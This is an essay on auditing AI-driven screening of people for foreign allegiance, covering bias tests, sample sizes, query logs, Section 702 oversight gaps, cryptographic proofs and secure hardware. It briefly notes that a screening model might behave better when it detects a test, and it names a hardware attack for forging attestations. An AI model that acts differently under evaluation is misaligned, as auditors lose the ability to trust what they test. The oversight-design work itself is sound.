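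A language model can score the same file differently each time, so the auditors should also submit identical copies to see how much the results vary by chance. Suppose they then submit 10,000 pairs of files that are identical except that one has a Chinese name and the other an English name, and in 90 pairs the system flags one file but not the other. If names had no effect, about 45 of those 90 flagged files would have Chinese names. If 60 did, chance alone would produce a split that uneven in only about two of every 1,000 such tests. The proposed rule bars ancestry from affecting a score at all, so this would be a breach, even though both files got the same result in 99.1 percent of the pairs.

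Most of the files would have to be borderline cases. Under the proposed limit, a screen flags only about 0.017 percent of innocent people, so 10,000 ordinary pairs would produce about two flags for each set of names, too few to compare. The files should also be as detailed as real ones, because Karvonen and Marks found bias that simple tests missed.

A paired test that changes only the name can miss proxies for ancestry elsewhere in the file. To look for these, auditors can train a second model to guess people's ancestry from the fields the agency is allowed to use. They need real records and ancestry data from the separate body that holds it. They then measure how often the model rates a random member of the minority as more likely to belong to it than a random non-member. A result near 50 percent means the fields reveal little about ancestry, and one near 100 percent means the model can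 almost always tell the two apart.

A high result shows that a screen could sort people by ancestry, but not that it does. To find out whether it does, auditors have to compare how often the system flags people of different ancestry who have the same listed conduct. The proposed rule allows a ratio of at most 1.1 between the groups' flag rates, which is very hard to verify from real flags. If a screen produces 180 flags, 20 of them in the minority, the measured ratio could easily be as low as 0.6 or as high as 1.6 by chance, even when the true ratio is 1. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 1 percent and 1.1 percent, auditors would need more than 160,000 people in each group. They would therefore have to pool several screens or rely mostly on constructed files.

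Auditors can test the officials as well as the software by adding files on invented people to the live system. Some would have a hidden salary from a foreign army, and others would have a foreign tie with an innocent explanation, such as an identity card that a parent applied for. A few trusted people would have to know which files were fake so that they could stop an arrest. If the system flagged 90 of 100 invented agents, its true detection rate for files like those would probably be between 82 and 95 percent.

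Real agents may leave none of the traces that auditors invent for their fake files. A system might also behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests. Auditors should therefore base the fake files on real ones and confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

Auditors can also use invented people to check deletion. Once officials have cleared these people and the 30 days have passed, auditors can search every agency's databases for their names. They can also put an odd, unique phrase in each file and test whether a later model can complete it, which would suggest that someone had trained the model on the data. A model that fails the test may still have been trained on the data.

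### How many cases an audit needs

If a screen makes errors at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n random cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Auditors who want 95 percent confidence need that chance to be at most 5 percent, which gives the rule of thumb applied earlier to Germany's search for sleepers:

n ≈ 3/r

If auditors run 3,000 random innocent people through a screen and it flags none of them, they can be 95 percent confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1 percent. But a rate just below that could still mean wrongly flagging up to 1,000 people in a million, and the example in the previous section allowed only 171. Confirming that lower rate would take about 17,500 innocent people with none flagged. This is practical because software can score that many files cheaply and investigators only have to look into the people it flags.

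To measure how many agents a screen misses, investigators would have to examine people it passed. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of those people were agents would take about 300,000 full investigations, all finding nothing. At 100 hours each, that is a year's work for 15,000 investigators. Even then, if a population of a million contained ten agents, the investigators could not rule out that the screen had missed them all, because ten in a million is 1 in 100,000. If they also wrongly accused one innocent person in 1,000, they would add about 300 false positives.

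Precision is easier to check, since the sample can come from the flags. The earlier example allowed 180 flags and assumed that at least one in 20, or nine, would be correct. Suppose a judge has officials closely investigate 60 of the 180, chosen at random, and they find no agents. If nine of the 180 were agents, that would happen only about 2 percent of the time, so the judge would have good grounds to stop the screen.

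The law also has to specify who bears the risk of a small sample. If a screen breaks the rule only when auditors prove that its error rate is too high, an agency can pass by giving them 50 files. It would be better to require the agency to show that the rate is below the limit, because the agency would then have a reason to allow a large sample.

### Checking how officials use the system

A fair model can still be misused, for example by an official who looks up a neighbor or a critic. Auditors need a record of every query, kept so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. One common method works like this:

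1. Whenever someone queries the system, the software records who it was, when, which person they searched for and which judge's order allowed it.
2. The software adds a fingerprint, a short string of characters that it computes from the new entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.
3. Every evening the agency sends the latest fingerprint to a court, which publishes it.

If someone later edits or deletes an entry, all later fingerprints will no longer match the published ones. A mismatch would be a breach, as would a query without a judge's order. The auditors need the full log and the judges' orders, but not the model.

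Checking the log will not uncover a search that the software never recorded. Searches have already gone unrecorded under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages with Americans. The FBI can search this collection for "U.S. persons," who are mainly citizens and permanent residents. After years of improper searches, including some for people involved in protests, Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring the Justice Department to audit every U.S.-person search the FBI recorded.

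The Justice Department's inspector general reported in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) that violations had fallen substantially and that most that remained were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors. The government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for the searches that department lawyers reviewed.

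But the audit did not cover some searches. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the department learned in August 2024 that FBI agents had a tool called an "advanced filter function." It let them choose from a list of people in contact with a foreign target and read those people's messages. The FBI did not count this as a search, so it kept no record of the agents' reasons, and nobody audited the tool's use. The tool stayed available until early 2025. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center told Congress that the number of searches and the rate of violations are therefore unknown. If agents made as many unrecorded searches as recorded ones, and a third of the unrecorded ones were improper, the true compliance rate would be about 83 percent.

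Auditors could narrow this gap by counting how many files the database sends out, instead of relying on the search software's log alone. If the database released 10,000 files and the log accounts for 6,000, there must be another way to get files out of the database.

Heavy auditing can also make employees too cautious. FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general they worried that employees were failing to run searches they should run and might miss a serious threat. Some FBI employees blamed "audit fatigue." Just Security proposes having a judge approve each search, so that an agent who asks for too much risks only a refusal. That would suit allegiance screening, where the proposed limits already require a judge.

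### Following each flag to its end

Auditors also need a register of each flag and its outcome. An entry would list the alleged conduct, the record offered as evidence, the official's view before seeing the score, any penalty, and the result of any hearing. A court should hold the register and allow additions but no deletions, so that an agency cannot remove failed cases, as the Justice Department removed some from its China Initiative web page.

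A penalty without independent evidence would be a breach, as would a flag without a recorded outcome. The auditors should compare the register with personnel, visa and detention records to find penalties that officials left out of it. They would still miss informal penalties, such as a withheld promotion, and could not tell why someone had resigned. The register also conflicts with the rule on deleting cleared people's files. The public version could use case numbers instead of names, with the key in the sealed copy that the court keeps for a few years.

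The register records what officials decided but doesn't show whether they were right. To test that, a panel from outside the agency could decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the score or the first decision. The sample should include some people the system never flagged, so that the panel does not assume everyone is a suspect. If the panel rejects 30 of 200 penalties, the panel and the officials must have made at least 30 errors between them. A legislature could treat disagreement above 5 percent as a breach. However, the panel reads the same records as the officials, so a false record like the one an FBI agent used against Anming Hu could mislead both.

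### Four tools for checking secret systems

All these checks require someone outside the agency to see secret material, and the public then has to trust that person. The four cryptographic tools below can reduce how much trust is needed by letting people check facts about information they cannot see.

A cryptographic commitment lets an auditor check whether the agency has changed its model or criteria. The agency adds a long random number to the model and criteria and publishes a hash of the whole package, a short code from which nobody can work out the contents. A year later, the agency gives the package to the auditor, who recomputes the hash. If the agency has changed even one criterion, the two hashes will not match.

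A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to Ben, who is color-blind. Ben hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. When she is right every time, Ben is convinced that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Modern versions replace the repeated questions with a short file that anyone can check. An agency could use such a proof to show that a person it searched for was named in a judge's secret order, without revealing who the person was.

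Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing one another the data. Suppose three agencies want to publish their total number of flags but keep their individual counts secret. Each agency splits its count into three random-looking shares that add up to the count, and sends one share to each of three courts.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Secret count |
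|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 50 | −61 | 23 | 12 |
| Agency B | −8 | 14 | 24 | 30 |
| Agency C | 19 | 40 | −54 | 5 |
| Total | 61 | −7 | −7 | 47 |

Each court publishes only the total of its own column, and the three totals add up to 47. No court learns any agency's count unless all three combine the shares they received. Real systems draw the shares from a very large range of numbers, so nobody can learn anything about a count from a single share.

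Private set intersection finds the names that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Each side scrambles its own list with a secret key, and the other side then scrambles it again with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a name on both lists ends up as the same string, while the other strings are meaningless. An agency could use this to compare its employees with a list of people on a foreign army's payroll and see only the matches. Variant spellings of a name produce completely different strings, so the method misses those matches.

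### What researchers have built with them

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposed using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to oversee automated decisions, including those that pick people for police scrutiny. The decision-maker commits to a rule in advance, then proves that it applied that rule in every case. This works even if all or part of the rule stays secret, as Kroll explained in a talk of the same name.

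*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a system for tracking the court orders that let American police obtain people's data from technology companies. Judges often keep these orders secret, and many stay secret because the court forgets about them. A judge who signs an order would post a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date its secrecy ends. The police would post a commitment to their request, with a proof that it matches an order, and the company would do the same for the data it hands over. Because a forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge, the design addresses cases like that of a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016 for spying on a love interest, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year.

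The computing demands were low even in 2018. Each proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create, and anyone could check it in well under a second. The courts could add up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds, though more complicated questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, could take tens of minutes. The researchers ran these tests with made-up data on a single computer, so a real court system would be slower and more prone to mistakes.

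Cryptography can also limit contact chaining. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) describes a method in which phone companies follow a suspect's contacts and give investigators a list of encrypted numbers. The investigators cannot read the numbers on their own, but they can use private set intersection to find any that also appear on another list. In *Privacy-Preserving Lawful Contact Chaining*, the same researchers report that a three-hop search producing 27,000 encrypted numbers took under two minutes. If the time grows in proportion, the search of 427,575 people in the earlier example would take about half an hour. An agency therefore can't justify holding everyone's phone records by claiming that the alternative is too slow. The phone companies could also enforce the proposed one-hop limit by refusing to go further without a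 new order from a judge.

Goldwasser and Park propose applying the same idea to secret legal rulings in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*. On March 17, 2026, the court that oversees Section 702 objected to the tools agencies use to filter the messages they collect. The public learned of the ruling only because The New York Times reported it in April, according to The American Prospect (2026). If the court had published a commitment on the day it ruled, people would at least have known the ruling existed and could have asked for it.

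### Proofs and secure chips for AI models

Proving what a large AI model did is much harder than proving that two names match, because each answer takes billions of calculations. zkLLM, a system released in 2024, could prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output, without revealing the model. At that speed, proving the results for all 27,000 Pentagon research awards one after another would take about nine months. Later systems are faster. ZKTorch, released in 2025, created proofs up to six times as quickly as an earlier general-purpose system.

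The agency could commit to all 27,000 scores and then prove only 300, which an auditor would pick at random. Proving them would take about three days at the 2024 speed. If all 300 proofs are valid, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the committed model produced at least 99 percent of the scores. The agency has to commit before the auditor chooses, since otherwise it could correct only the scores in the sample.

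Secure hardware requires less computation. Some processors can run software in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying which program ran there. An auditor can run a test on an agency's secret model inside the sealed area, so that neither side sees the other's material and both can trust the result. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype in 2025 and used it to run standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In 2024 benchmarks, sealing a model inside Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical queries by less than 7 percent.

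Whoever holds the computer may be able to break into it. In October 2025, researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors, which would let an attacker forge the signed statements. The attack requires physical access, which the agency under audit would have if it kept the computer in its own building. A court or another neutral body should therefore house the computer used for audits.

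### What no proof covers

A proof that a model ran correctly doesn't show that its input was accurate. If a company register wrongly lists a researcher as employed by a Chinese laboratory, the agency can still prove that its model handled the false record correctly. The proof might make the mistake harder to challenge, because officials could describe the result as mathematically verified.

A second screening system that the audit doesn't cover is just as serious a problem. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot force people to record what they really did. In their design, a company can notice if the police log one request and send another, and the police can notice if the company hands over the wrong data. But if the two cooperate, they can log nothing. In allegiance screening, the agency that holds the data and the agency that searches it may report to the same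 president and so have little reason to expose each other.

Proving that officials followed a rule also doesn't show that the rule was fair. In 1943 the Japanese American Joint Board could have proved that it deducted a point from every Buddhist, but the rule would still have been unfair. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim makes a related objection to the proposal by Kroll and colleagues. She argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. A model can apply the same rule to everyone and still flag one group most often if past investigations filled that group's files with allegations.

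### Who would run the checks

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they review and can usually see classified files. The Justice Department's inspector general exposed how the FBI had held the September 11 detainees without clearing them. But a president can dismiss inspectors general, and Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* describes their summary firings across the federal government in early 2025. An agency's internal auditors are even weaker. The FBI's internal audit office has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 its employees learned that it would lose its separate status and its assistant director's post.

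Courts can order an agency to stop, as the surveillance court did with the NSA in 2009, but that court learned of the violations from the government. The court also depends on the executive branch to publish its rulings. The director of national intelligence missed the September 13, 2026, deadline to release the March ruling, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026).

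Security-cleared advocates could make courts less dependent on the government's account. The surveillance court has been able to call on a panel of outside lawyers since 2015. For allegiance screening, such a lawyer should be able to order a paired test or a search for unlogged queries, because a model's output is very hard to challenge by argument alone. An advocate still could not ask about a program that nobody had mentioned to the court.

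Legislatures can refuse to renew a program, but that may not end it. Section 702 expired in June 2026 after Congress failed to extend it, but collection continued because the law lets the court's annual approval run its full term. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) had explained this before the law expired. The current approval lasts until March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in November some members were trying to revive the program through the annual defense bill, before a new Democratic majority that would probably reform it took over. A screening law with an end date should therefore state that existing orders end on the same day.

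Lawmakers also struggle to get information in time. In June 2026, three days before Section 702 was due to expire, the Cato Institute (2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden had been unable to get a surveillance court ruling released. The institute had requested FBI records about violations, and the bureau planned to send the first 128 pages in August.

Whistleblowers can reveal what every other check misses, including a hidden second system. For example, Edward Snowden disclosed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2013. But a government cannot rely on a whistleblower coming forward, and those who do may lose their jobs or face prosecution. A law could protect any employee who reports an unlogged search directly to the court.

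### The privacy board since 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was once the closest thing to the kind of auditor that allegiance screening would need. Its members came from both parties and could see classified files. In 2014 they checked, one by one, the cases the NSA had cited as successes for its phone records program.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board should have five members and needs three to conduct oversight business. In early 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Felten is a computer scientist who co-wrote *Accountable Algorithms*. A judge ordered their reinstatement that May, but the D.C. Circuit suspended the order on July 1 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The appeals court then put the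 case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar dispute about the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The board's case was apparently still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026) urged the appeals court to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Felten's term would have ended by January 2026, so winning would not give him his seat back.

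The board's staff still publish reports under a rule the full board adopted in 2024. In April 2026 they praised Section 702 and warned that too few searches for Americans could lead the FBI to miss threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports critics' objection that this was the work of a single member and not of an independent board. The objection is fair, though the Justice Department's inspector general had also found that compliance was improving and had heard similar worries about missed threats. The staff have also criticized the FBI, in a later report listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* that found the bureau's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and did little to direct its resources. The board can therefore still produce useful work, but it has no member from the other party who could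 dissent from a report or press for an inquiry.

After the Supreme Court's ruling, an American auditor whom the president cannot fire would probably have to sit outside the executive branch. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could do this, but intelligence agencies have often resisted its inquiries. A court could also appoint auditors for each screen it authorizes. This seems better because a judge could refuse to let a screen start until the auditors had access.

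### The best check for each constraint

| Constraint | Best check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A specific danger | A cleared advocate challenges the facts before the judge rules | Officials may give the court false facts |
| A closed list of conduct | Invented files containing only unlisted behavior | Officials may act on unlisted facts without recording them |
| No effect of ancestry | Paired files, then flag rates among people with the same conduct | Real flags are too few to confirm a ratio of 1.1 |
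| One step of contacts | Encrypted chaining that needs a new order for each step | Agencies may buy the same data elsewhere |
| A limit on flags | A public count, and a judge's random sample | Nobody can measure how many agents the screen missed |
| Flags only as leads | Outsiders decide a sample of cases again without seeing the score | A false record misleads both sets of reviewers |
| A hearing before any penalty | Comparing the outcome register with personnel, visa and detention records | Informal penalties and resignations leave little trace |
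| Deletion | Searching for invented people after officials clear them | Copies may survive on systems the auditors don't know about |
| An end date | The court confirms that access has stopped and all orders have ended | The legislature may renew the program out of habit |
| No other use | Comparing every query with the judge's order and the database's own count | A second system may be outside the audit |
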